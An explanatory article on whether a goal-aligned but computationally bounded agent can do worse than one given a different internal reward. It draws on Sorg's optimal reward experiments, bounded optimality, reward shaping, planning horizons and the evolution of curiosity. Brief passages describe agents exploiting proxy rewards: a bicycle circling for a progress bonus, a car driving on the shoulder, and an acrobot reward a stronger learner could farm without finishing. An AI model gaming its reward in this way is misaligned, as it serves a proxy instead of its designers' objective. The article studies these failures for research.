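# Whether an aligned intelligence may be computationally suboptimal, and what alignment costs under bounded resources

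## What it means for an aligned agent to be suboptimal

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals or behaviour fit the intentions of the people responsible for them. Researchers often study it with a simple model in which an agent receives observations, chooses actions, and tries to maximise a number called its reward. The obvious reward to give an agent is its designer's own objective, and no other reward does better if the agent has unlimited computation. Real agents are *bounded*, meaning they have limited computation, memory, data or time, and a bounded agent can sometimes serve its designer better by pursuing a different objective.

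The designer of a chess program wants it to win, but a reward for winning arrives only at the end of a game. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis on choosing goals for limited agents, points out that a signal this rare takes a lot of computation to plan for and is hard to learn from. A reward for taking the opponent's queen may therefore help, even though the designer never cared about queens themselves. Such substitutes can also go wrong. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with a small bonus for travelling towards its destination. The bicycle went in circles until they added a penalty for travelling away from the destination.

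### Two goals and two senses of "aligned"

The *designer's objective* is what the designer uses to judge how well an agent does. For animals, natural selection takes the designer's place. The *internal goal* is what the agent plans or learns to maximize. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when a reward can express a purpose, separately considers the case where one party holds the preferences and another does the maximizing. It allows for a designer who observes more than the agent.

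A *proxy* is an internal goal that stands in for the designer's objective because it is easier to compute, observe or learn. Designers use proxies for different reasons. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent optimizes a proxy because the designer's preferences are too complex to write down exactly. The designer of the chess program knows exactly what winning is, but still adds a goal involving the queen because it makes the program play better.

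Because an agent's internal goal can differ from its designer's objective, "aligned" has two meanings. An agent is *goal-aligned* if its internal goal is the designer's objective. It is *outcome-aligned* if its behavior serves the designer's objective well, whatever its internal goal. A chess program whose only goal is to win, but which searches so long that it loses on the clock, is goal-aligned but not outcome-aligned. A program whose goal is to capture queens, and which wins most of its games, is outcome-aligned but not goal-aligned. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* makes a similar distinction. It calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous, and uses "intent alignment" for a property of the agent's aims. The terms match only loosely, because impact alignment just requires the absence of bad actions, whereas outcome alignment is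 a matter of degree.

Most of the confusion about whether alignment makes an agent less capable comes from merging these meanings. The claim that an aligned agent may be suboptimal is plausible for goal-aligned agents with limited resources. It is close to a contradiction for outcome-aligned agents, at least if performance is measured by the designer's objective, because they count as outcome-aligned by serving that objective well. The claim is also separate from the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

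### The best program for a limited machine

An agent is suboptimal only relative to some standard. The classical standard is perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected value given what the agent has observed so far. A perfectly rational agent need not know everything, but it must work out the best action instantly. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is an extreme version. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's ideal policy maximizes expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account.

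Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. They distinguish an agent function, which is an abstract rule that assigns an action to every history of observations, from an agent program, which is the code that produces those actions on a particular machine $M$. A perfectly rational agent has the function $f$ that scores highest among all functions:

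$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V$ is the expected value of the resulting history, by the designer's measure, over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. Usually no program on $M$ can produce this function, because the next observation arrives before the machine has finished computing. A *bounded-optimal* agent has the program $l$ that scores highest among the programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ which the machine can run:

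$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The maximization is now over programs, and each program's score depends partly on its running time. In chess, for example, a program could search the game tree to the end and pick the theoretically best move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that this might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Under tournament rules, that program would lose every game on time. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the best expected score on the same computer, and it uses many shortcuts and is sometimes wrong about the best move.

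Russell and Subramanian's arithmetic for deadlines is a small example of the same point. Suppose a machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 4 seconds, the best program runs the 2-second rule and gets 0.2, because the better actions would be found too late to use. If the deadline is 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second rule. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for any known deadline, the best program runs the single highest-value rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value by a fixed amount, the best program runs the rule with the highest value after that reduction.

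Subtracting the computation an agent uses from its reward in this way is compatible with goal alignment. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) gives the example of a program that turns a solar panel towards the sun. The program's computation uses some of the energy the panel gathers, so the designer can set the reward to the energy gathered minus the energy used for computing. That reward is still the designer's objective, which was to deliver power to the grid.

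Russell and Subramanian treat the designer's measure as external to the agent. They write that some designs represent it explicitly, "but this is by no means required". A bounded-optimal program might pursue the designer's objective, pursue a proxy, or have no recognizable goal.

### Why a free choice of goal cannot hurt

Suppose now that the designer chooses both an internal goal $g$ and a design $d$, where the design covers everything else about the agent, such as how far ahead it plans and how it learns. Let $V(g, d)$ be the expected amount of the designer's objective that results, and let $g^*$ be the designer's objective itself. Then

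$$\max_{g,\,d} V(g, d) \;\geq\; \max_{d} V(g^*, d).$$

The left side is the best the designer can do with any permitted goal, and the right side is the best the designer can do with a goal-aligned agent. Every option on the right is also an option on the left, so the left side cannot be smaller. As Sorg states, this requires $g^*$ to be among the permitted goals. The difference between the two sides is the *cost of direct pursuit*, which is how much of the designer's objective a bounded agent gives up by pursuing that objective instead of the best available internal goal.

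So far this is trivial, because it would hold even if the difference were always zero. The substantive claim is that the difference is often greater than zero for bounded agents and vanishes for unbounded ones. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjectured that the first part holds in "many environments", and Sorg made it the central claim of one chapter of his thesis. "Many" allows exceptions, and only specific cases can show how common the gap is, so Sorg and his colleagues ran experiments with simulated foragers.

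Showing that an aligned agent with unlimited computation is not suboptimal requires no experiment. Among all possible rules for choosing actions from observations, at least one does best by the designer's objective, or comes as close to the best as one likes. An agent with unlimited computation that pursues this objective finds such a rule, and no other goal can lead to a better one. The agent may still be ignorant of its surroundings, because it only has to make the best possible use of what it observes.

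If the designer could choose any program that fits on the machine, the gap would close for bounded agents too, because the designer could install the bounded-optimal program and call $g^*$ its goal, even if the program ignored $g^*$. Sorg excludes this by considering only agents that try to maximize the goal they are given. The restriction is reasonable, because designers build goals into agents when they do not know the best behaviour in advance. But it means that the loss from pursuing a goal directly depends on how the agent plans or learns as well as on the machine, so a better planner on the same machine may have a smaller loss.

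Finding the better goal also takes computation. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) separates two claims that the inequality doesn't distinguish. "Weak mitigation" means that some goal makes a limited agent do better than the designer's objective would. "Strong mitigation" means that the agent still does better when the search for that goal has to use part of the same computing budget. A designer with a fixed budget has reason to use part of it to look for a different goal only if strong mitigation holds. Weak mitigation can be enough if someone else has done the search, or if the agent will use the result for a long time.

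### A corridor with food at the end

In a small numerical example, an agent starts in cell 0, at the left end of a corridor of ten cells numbered 0 to 9, and the food is in cell 9. The designer wants the agent to reach the food in as few steps as possible. At each step, the agent considers every sequence of up to three moves and takes the first move of the one it predicts will bring the most reward, preferring sooner reward to later. If all sequences look equally good, it picks a direction at random, except at the left wall, where it can only step right.

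Give this agent the designer's objective, a reward for food and for nothing else. In cells 0 to 5 the food is more than three steps away, so every plan promises zero and the agent wanders. Let $T(k)$ be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell $k$ to cell 6, where the food comes into view. Then $T(6) = 0$, $T(0) = 1 + T(1)$ because of the wall, and in between

$$T(k) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T(k-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}T(k+1).$$

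The solution is $T(k) = 36 - k^2$. From cell 0, the agent wanders for 36 steps on average and then walks the last 3 directly, for an average total of 39.

When the same agent is rewarded for every step to the right, it walks straight to the food in 9 steps. Its reward does not depend on reaching the food, yet it does more than four times as well by the designer's objective. Pursuing the food directly takes 30 more steps. Repeating the calculation for other planning depths gives the following averages.

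| Steps of look-ahead | Reward for food | Reward for moving right | Cost of direct pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| 1 | 65 | 9 | 56 |
| 3 | 39 | 9 | 30 |
| 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

An agent that looks nine steps ahead can see the food from the start, so the designer's objective serves it as well as any other goal. If the agent cannot look ahead at all, it wanders whatever its reward. Another goal works better than the designer's only between these extremes, where the agent can plan well enough to follow a goal but not well enough to see how to reach the designer's.

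The reward for moving right works because it encodes the designer's knowledge that the food is on the right, which the planner cannot discover within three steps. If the food is instead at the left end and the agent starts at the right end, the food-seeking agent still needs 39 steps, because its situation is a mirror image of the first. The agent rewarded for moving right stays against the right wall and never finds the food. More look-ahead does not help, because it would still plan to stay there. Its outcome alignment held only in the first corridor, while the goal-aligned agent reached the food in both, though slowly.

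### Three different costs

The 30 steps in the corridor are a loss from direct pursuit. Discussions of what an agent loses by being aligned often concern two other quantities, and a result about one of the three is not evidence about the others.

The *alignment tax* is the capability, computation or time that developers give up to make a system aligned. For language models, they usually measure it as a drop in test scores. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites findings that base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants, beat their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports results for Gemma 4 (31B) on 121,305 test items that require a model to prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one. The further training turned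 14.5% of the items from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right, a net tax of 11.6 percentage points. The comparison did not include a search for the internal goal that would serve the developer best. Developers also mainly want assistants for things other than judging grammar, so a model can get worse at this test and still serve the developer's objective better than before.

The *cost of working out the goal* is the computation or communication needed to find out what the designer's objective requires. Sorg sets it to zero by assuming that designers understand their own preferences. His example of a self-driving car shows how much this leaves out. A designer punishes crashes and rewards arrival, then finds the car driving on the shoulder because no one told it not to. Tom Griffiths, who studies human cognition at Princeton, describes a harder version of the problem on the website Edge.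 A superintelligent system that infers what people want by watching them will see that they have not found a cure for cancer. It needs a model of how minds with limited resources pursue their aims to avoid concluding that people do not care about finding one.

The corridor agent loses 30 steps even though it doesn't have to find out what its designer wants. The designer wants food found quickly, and the reward for food expresses that wish completely. For the system that Griffiths imagines, the only difficulty may be finding out what people's aims are, because with enough computing power it would lose nothing by pursuing them directly.

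## Foraging and planning programs that do better with a different goal

Sorg and colleagues tested their conjecture mostly in small simulated worlds where a bird looks for worms. The designer counts the worms eaten, while the bird plans to maximize whatever reward the designer gives it. For each world, the researchers searched for the reward that led the bird to eat the most worms.

Sorg calls this search the *optimal reward problem*. Let $G(R)$ be an agent that pursues reward $R$, and let $h$ be the history that results when it acts in environment $M$. The designer scores histories with $U_O$ and looks for the permitted reward with the highest expected score:

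$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,]$$

The best reward depends on the agent $G$, and therefore on its limits. A designer who gives the bird a better planner may also have to change its reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto posed this problem for animals in 2009, with evolution as the designer.

### Six types of agent

Sorg and colleagues combined two kinds of reward with three ways of choosing everything else about the agent, such as its planning depth or learning rate. Each letter in the table stands for the resulting agent's expected score on the designer's measure.

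| Reward | A fixed design | The best design within the bounds | The best design without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own | A | B | C |
| The best internal reward | D | E | F |

Because extra options cannot lower the best score, A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. In these terms, the conjecture is that B < E in many environments. Sorg and colleagues also conjectured that the benefit disappears when nothing limits the design, which means that C = F. (Their paper prints the letters E and F at this point, but their reasoning concerns C and F, and Sorg states the claim for that pair in his thesis.)

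Finding the best design within the bounds is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with D, which use the same fixed design with different rewards. If that design is poor, this comparison can exaggerate the difference between B and E.

### Varying how far the bird looks ahead

In the first experiment, the bird lives on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows, so each is a corridor with a dead end on the right. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry. It learns a model of the world, an estimate of where each action leads, by counting what happened when it took that action before. It then plans a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses at random between actions that look equally good.

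The longest trip to a worm requires 8 steps of look-ahead. With the designer's reward, a bird that plans less far ahead sometimes wanders at random, like the agent in the corridor example. To make it search more systematically, Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently:

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 just after the bird has eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The bonus term is 0 if the bird took the action one step ago and 0.9 if it took it ten steps ago. With $\beta_E = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$, the formula gives the designer's reward.

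For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights with simulated runs of 10,000 steps. They compared the resulting reward with the designer's over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials. As in the corridor, the choice of reward made no difference at depth 0 or once the bird planned far enough ahead, here from depth 8 upwards. The internal reward helped at the depths in between, most of all in the middle of the range.

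At some planning depths, the bird with the internal reward did at least as well as a directly rewarded bird that planned two steps further. The bird has five actions to choose from at each step, so planning two steps further means considering up to 25 times as many action sequences.

### A forager that does worse than chance

The second experiment uses the same grid, but the bird can now see the worm only when standing on it. The bird plans without any depth limit, but it treats what it currently sees as the complete state of the world, so it plans without considering which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

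| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that wants only worms catches almost none. Sorg reports that it tends to get stuck exploring the same location, and the rules of the world suggest how this happens. Suppose the bird finds its first worm in the top corridor. Its model now contains one place where worms appear, and it may contain no other, because the model assumes that untried actions have no effect. The bird keeps returning to the top corridor, but the next worm is in one of the other two and stays there until the bird eats it. Each failed visit lowers the estimated chance of a worm in the top corridor but never to zero, so another visit still looks like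 the best plan. A bird that moves at random eventually enters the other corridors.

More planning doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In a later experiment in a similar world, Sorg found that birds with the designer's reward did worse when they planned several steps ahead than when they planned only one. The loss from pursuing the designer's goal directly shrinks when the agent gets more of whatever it lacks, which for this bird was memory rather than planning power.

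The best internal reward weighted the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Sorg explains that the bonus must be large to outweigh the model's false predictions that food is nearby.

The internal reward led to about 8,700 times as many worms as the designer's reward, but that baseline is weak, because a bird moving at random would have done far better than the directly rewarded bird. Compared with random movement, the gain is about twelvefold. Occasional random steps might also have freed the directly rewarded bird from its trap.

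The other reason is that the bonus contains a memory. To calculate $c$, the agent has to record when it last took each action in each place. The directly rewarded bird's planner had no such record, so the experiment changed the bird's goal and its memory at the same time. An unbounded agent that kept track of the worm's possible locations did best. But planning with that much memory can take a lot of computation, because the planner has to consider every combination of what the agent sees and what it remembers. Putting a little memory into the reward instead does not enlarge the planner's model.

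### A dark room, a fan and a swinging arm

In the third and fourth experiments, the bird's model cannot represent one part of its world. In the Dark Room world, the bird cannot tell apart the two cells of a dark room. Worms appear alternately in the top right and bottom right corners, and the short way between them leads through the room. The bird's model pools its experience from both cells, so it seems to the bird that it could enter the room on one side and leave on the other. The directly rewarded bird repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side.

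In the Windy world, a fan in the bottom middle cell blows away from the worm. In that cell, 95% of the bird's actions fail and move it in the wrong direction. The bird's model cannot represent this wind because it assumes that the bird's next position does not depend on where the worm is. With the designer's reward, the bird tries to push past the fan, although walking around it is faster.

Sorg and colleagues gave both birds a penalty for being in places where their recent predictions had been wrong. In both worlds, one move in ten fails at random. These failures cause errors that average out to zero if the model is correct, so the penalty can distinguish a wrong model from bad luck. Because every model is poor at first, they also gave the birds a small bonus for actions they had seldom tried, and this bonus faded with experience.

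| Reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trap | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rounded weights were 0.25 for eating, −1 for prediction errors and 0.05 for novelty. They worked almost equally well in both worlds, so the reward did more than encode the solution to one maze. Sorg and colleagues call this evidence "small and preliminary". Both worlds also offer a detour around the part the bird cannot model. If the only way to the food led through the dark room, a strong penalty for prediction errors could keep the bird from reaching the food.

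The fifth experiment uses the acrobot, a standard problem that other researchers had designed. It is a simulated arm with two links that hangs from a fixed joint. A program can apply torque only at the elbow, and it has to swing the tip above a line one arm's length above the fixed joint. The designer wants it to do this 50 times in as few steps as possible. The program uses Q-learning, so it estimates the long-run reward from each action and adjusts the estimate after every step, without building a model. It also groups similar angles and speeds together, so it can't give them separate estimates.

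Sorg and colleagues added a reward for the height of the tip. It helped at every resolution they tried except the coarsest, where the program's estimates were too crude to use the information. They also found that improving the reward often helped more than choosing a better resolution. This partly answers the worry about comparing fixed designs, because they varied the design as well as the reward.

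The best reward they found was roughly $-0.1 + h$ per step, where $h$ is the height of the tip and ranges from −1 to 1. The finish line is at 0.5, so a tip that stayed between 0.1 and 0.5 would collect a positive reward at every step without finishing. The limited learner did not exploit this, but a stronger one might, as often happens when a proxy is optimized harder.

### A different goal, or only a hint?

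A designer might object that none of this requires giving up the original goal. A chess program can guide its play by treating the queen as a sign that it is likely to win, while winning remains its only goal.

The theory of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to help an agent learn, makes this distinction exact. Give every state $s$ a number $L(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma L(s') - L(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. Over $H$ steps, the additions cancel except at the two ends:

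$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)] = \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0)$$

If the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right disappears as $H$ grows, leaving $-L(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. An unlimited planner therefore has the same best behaviour with or without the additions. In 1999, Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can lead to worse behaviour in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended this work by characterizing the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal behaviour.

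*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards without this form. The bicycle circled because the original bonus rewarded progress towards the destination but did not penalize moving away. A potential that rises towards the destination would add reward on one half of the circle and subtract the same amount on the other.

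The guarantee holds for unlimited planners, but a bounded agent can still fail with a bad potential. Suppose we return to the ten-cell corridor, use each cell's number as its potential, and add the resulting bonus to the reward for food. A three-step planner now prefers plans that end further to the right, so it walks straight to the food in cell 9. But if it starts at the right wall and the food is in cell 0, it stays at the wall. An unlimited planner with the same reward finds the food in both cases.

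Sorg showed that, for a planner with a fixed depth, a potential has the same effect as scoring the last position of each plan. Chess programs commonly score positions this way when they cannot search to the end of the game. If limited depth is the planner's only problem and each score is the true long-run value of the position, the planner behaves perfectly. A hint would then have been enough in the first foraging experiment, at least once the bird had learned an accurate model. But finding the true long-run values amounts to solving the original problem.

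A similar result holds for many learning agents. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that rewards of this form have the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates. In such cases, it makes more sense to describe the designer as giving the agent initial knowledge than as giving it another goal.

Hints of this kind could not have helped the birds in the second, third and fourth experiments. Those birds planned without a depth limit, and the hints cancel out in a wrong model just as they do in the real world, so a potential that depended only on what the bird currently saw would have left its plans unchanged. The bird in the Dark Room needs to prefer one route over another when both lead to the worm. Sorg proved that potentials cannot express such preferences, although general rewards can.

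Sorg's clearest example of a different goal is a world called Fish-or-Bait. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Worms are easy to get, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm past some barriers without eating it. The agent uses Q-learning and needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and punished the agent for eating fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The agent had time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps, the best reward instead punished eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. With the designer's reward, the agent did not switch to fishing until the lifetime reached 40,000 steps, even though Sorg added the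 most helpful constant to that reward. Choosing the best reward therefore depended on knowing the agent's lifetime, and a designer who misjudged it could have punished the agent for what it should have been doing.

### The cost of finding the better reward

The foraging experiments show only weak mitigation, because the designer found the internal reward by running the bird many times in advance, and the bird's computing time did not include those runs. To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues divided a program into a part that chooses actions and a part that learns which reward to give the first part, and counted the computing time of both. They compared this program with one that spent all its time planning for the designer's reward.

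In a small foraging world, learning a reward worked better than planning directly for the designer's reward when the program had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, direct planning was better, and a direct planner that looked 11 steps ahead acted optimally. In a larger world, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds when the planner had a correct model. When it had to learn the model, learning a reward was better at every time limit that Bratman and colleagues tried.

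In a simulated taxi task, the program had to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. When the planner had a correct model and less than about 4 milliseconds per decision, choosing a different reward in each situation helped because it gave the planner subgoals it could reach with little computation. The same method did not do well when the planner had to learn the model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the planner's changing behaviour may have misled the part of the program that was learning the rewards.

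They also tested the method on the board game Othello, whose full-size version has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions. The reward part learned how much to reward the planner for holding each square. At the largest settings, learning this reward nearly doubled the time per decision. But the reward also made a smaller search more effective, so the program played better than the direct planner when both had the same computing time.

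These results make it less likely that a different goal helps only because the designer did computation that isn't counted against the agent. Some of the designer's work is still uncounted, since people chose the features that the reward could use, such as how recently the bird had visited a place or which squares a player held. The method also needs time to learn, and each Othello trial lasted 30,000 games. An agent that had to perform well in its first game would benefit much less.

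### Planning for a shorter future than the one that counts

A lack of data can also make a different goal useful. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied a planner that has to learn how its environment works from a limited number of observations. The designer judges the planner with a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner can choose its actions with a smaller one, $\gamma$, which gives it a more short-sighted goal than the designer's. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for only about 0.1%.

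The planner observes the result of each action in each state $n$ times, estimates the probabilities of the outcomes, and plans as if these estimates were exact. Long plans combine many estimates, so their errors accumulate. A planner that gives weight to distant rewards may choose a bad action because errors in its estimates make a long path look better than it is.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a small sample. They count the policies, or complete rules for acting, that could be optimal under some set of outcome probabilities when the rewards are known. If $\gamma = 0$, there is usually only one such policy, which always takes the largest immediate reward, so errors about later outcomes can't affect it. The number of policies never falls as $\gamma$ grows, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1, almost every possible policy counts. They prove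 this by showing that any policy that is optimal for a short-sighted planner in one world is also optimal for a far-sighted planner in a slower version of that world, where the state often stays the same.

Their main theorem limits how much the planner can lose, by the judge's measure, compared with the best possible policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in the worst starting state is at most

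$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of policies just described. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative and that the planner knows them exactly.

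The first term is the loss from having the wrong goal. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the difference between $1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most reward the planner can miss by discounting too heavily. This term is zero when the planner uses the judge's discount factor. The second term is the loss from having a wrong model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the planner gets more data.

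One example has 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a judge with a discount factor of 0.9, and $\delta = 0.05$. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible policies, and using this number for every $\gamma$ can only make the bound larger. The totals are as follows.

| Planner's discount factor | First term | Bound with 1,000 observations of each action in each state | With 3,000 | With 10,000 |
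|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 5.2 |

Of these three discount factors, 0.5 has the lowest bound with 1,000 observations, 0.8 with 3,000, and the judge's own 0.9 with 10,000, so the best choice moves towards the judge's goal as the amount of data increases.

These bounds are very loose. No policy in this example can lose more than 10, so a guarantee of 8.7 is weak and one of 16.5 adds no information. The example also suggests that overfitting to a large set of policies accounts for only a small part of the bound. Increasing the number of policies from 1 to 1,024 multiplies the second term by about 1.4. Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 25, even with the number of policies fixed, because errors accumulate over more steps.

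In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and set the discount factor used to judge the planner to 0.99. The planner learned from between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. On average, the best discount factor for the planner stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. It also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual environment.

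They found the same pattern in a larger problem, where the planner had a correct simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated futures for each decision. Futures of intermediate length gave the best results. When the planner could run 100,000 simulations instead of 5,000, it did best with longer futures. Here a shorter horizon both saved computation and improved the decisions.

The planner can also find a suitable discount factor without collecting more data. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned with two of them, and used the third to score the resulting policy with the judge's discount factor. They repeated this for different values of $\gamma$ and got losses close to those of the best fixed value for each amount of data. This kind of search still requires someone to know the judge's goal, because that goal is used to choose between the candidates.

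The benefit depends on the model being wrong. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, considers planners with accurate models, for which a shorter horizon saves computation but risks worse plans. A planner can also rely on its model more in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly prediction errors build up around each state and sets the planning horizon accordingly. Agents using this method learned more efficiently than those using the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

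These results are consistent with the claim that an agent with unlimited computation loses nothing by pursuing its designer's objective. In the experiments with random environments, Jiang and colleagues let the planner compute the exact best policy for its estimated model, but the planner ignored the possibility that the model was wrong. With unlimited computation, it could instead assign a probability to every possible environment, update these probabilities after each observation, and plan for all of the environments at once. If the initial probabilities were the designer's own, no other goal could give it a higher expected score by the designer's measure.

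Planning for every possible environment usually takes far too much computation. Sorg studied an agent that saves computation by planning only for the average environment, though it still tracks how probable each environment is. It does poorly with the designer's reward, because a plan for the average environment gives it no reason to find out which environment it is in. Sorg added a bonus for actions whose results are still uncertain, and proved that the agent explores efficiently when the bonus is suitably scaled.

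## Why natural selection did not make animals want fitness

Several of Sorg's simulated agents did better with a bonus for neglected or uncertain actions, and many animals seem to have a similar built-in reward. In 1950, Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles, though they were given nothing for solving them. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. For animals, the designer's objective is reproductive success, or *fitness*, and food, sex, status and novelty are all internal goals that differ from it.

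In an older theory, the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, animals start with a few needs, such as hunger and thirst, and whatever regularly comes before the satisfaction of a need becomes rewarding too. Animals would then enjoy exploring because it had led them to food. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) lists the evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. Learned rewards also weaken unless the original reward keeps following them, but exploration stays rewarding without it. Most psychologists concluded that the reward for exploring is innate, which raises the question of why selection would favour it.

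### A search for the fittest reward

Singh and colleagues tried to answer this by simulating the search for a good reward. Their first experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners contain boxes, which gives six possible worlds. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens one, the box stays half open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it during that step. The open box then has a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats in its life.

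The agent uses Q-learning, like the program that controlled the acrobot. Its reward can depend on whether it is hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on where it is. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such rewards and kept the one with which the agent ate the most on average. They did this once for lives of 10,000 steps with food available throughout, and once for lives of 20,000 steps in which the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

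| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
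| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both winning rewards favour eating, but they also favour opening a box, which adds nothing to fitness by itself. In the second column, the reward for opening a box is negative, but it is the highest reward a hungry agent can get, so the agent seeks it out.

The benefit is clearest when food appears only after 10,000 steps. Until then, a reward based only on eating is the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to learn where the boxes are. An agent rewarded for opening boxes learns the way to both of them and can start eating as soon as food appears. Rewarding box-opening works because agents need to open boxes in all six worlds. The boxes' locations differ from world to world, so each agent has to learn them for itself.

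The winning reward also changed what the agents did once there was food. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed, which takes ten steps on average. Agents with the best reward walked back and forth between the two boxes, which usually takes less time. Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing probability to make walking the better strategy, so the experiment shows that such worlds are possible but not that they are common. Under some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more often but spent too little time eating.

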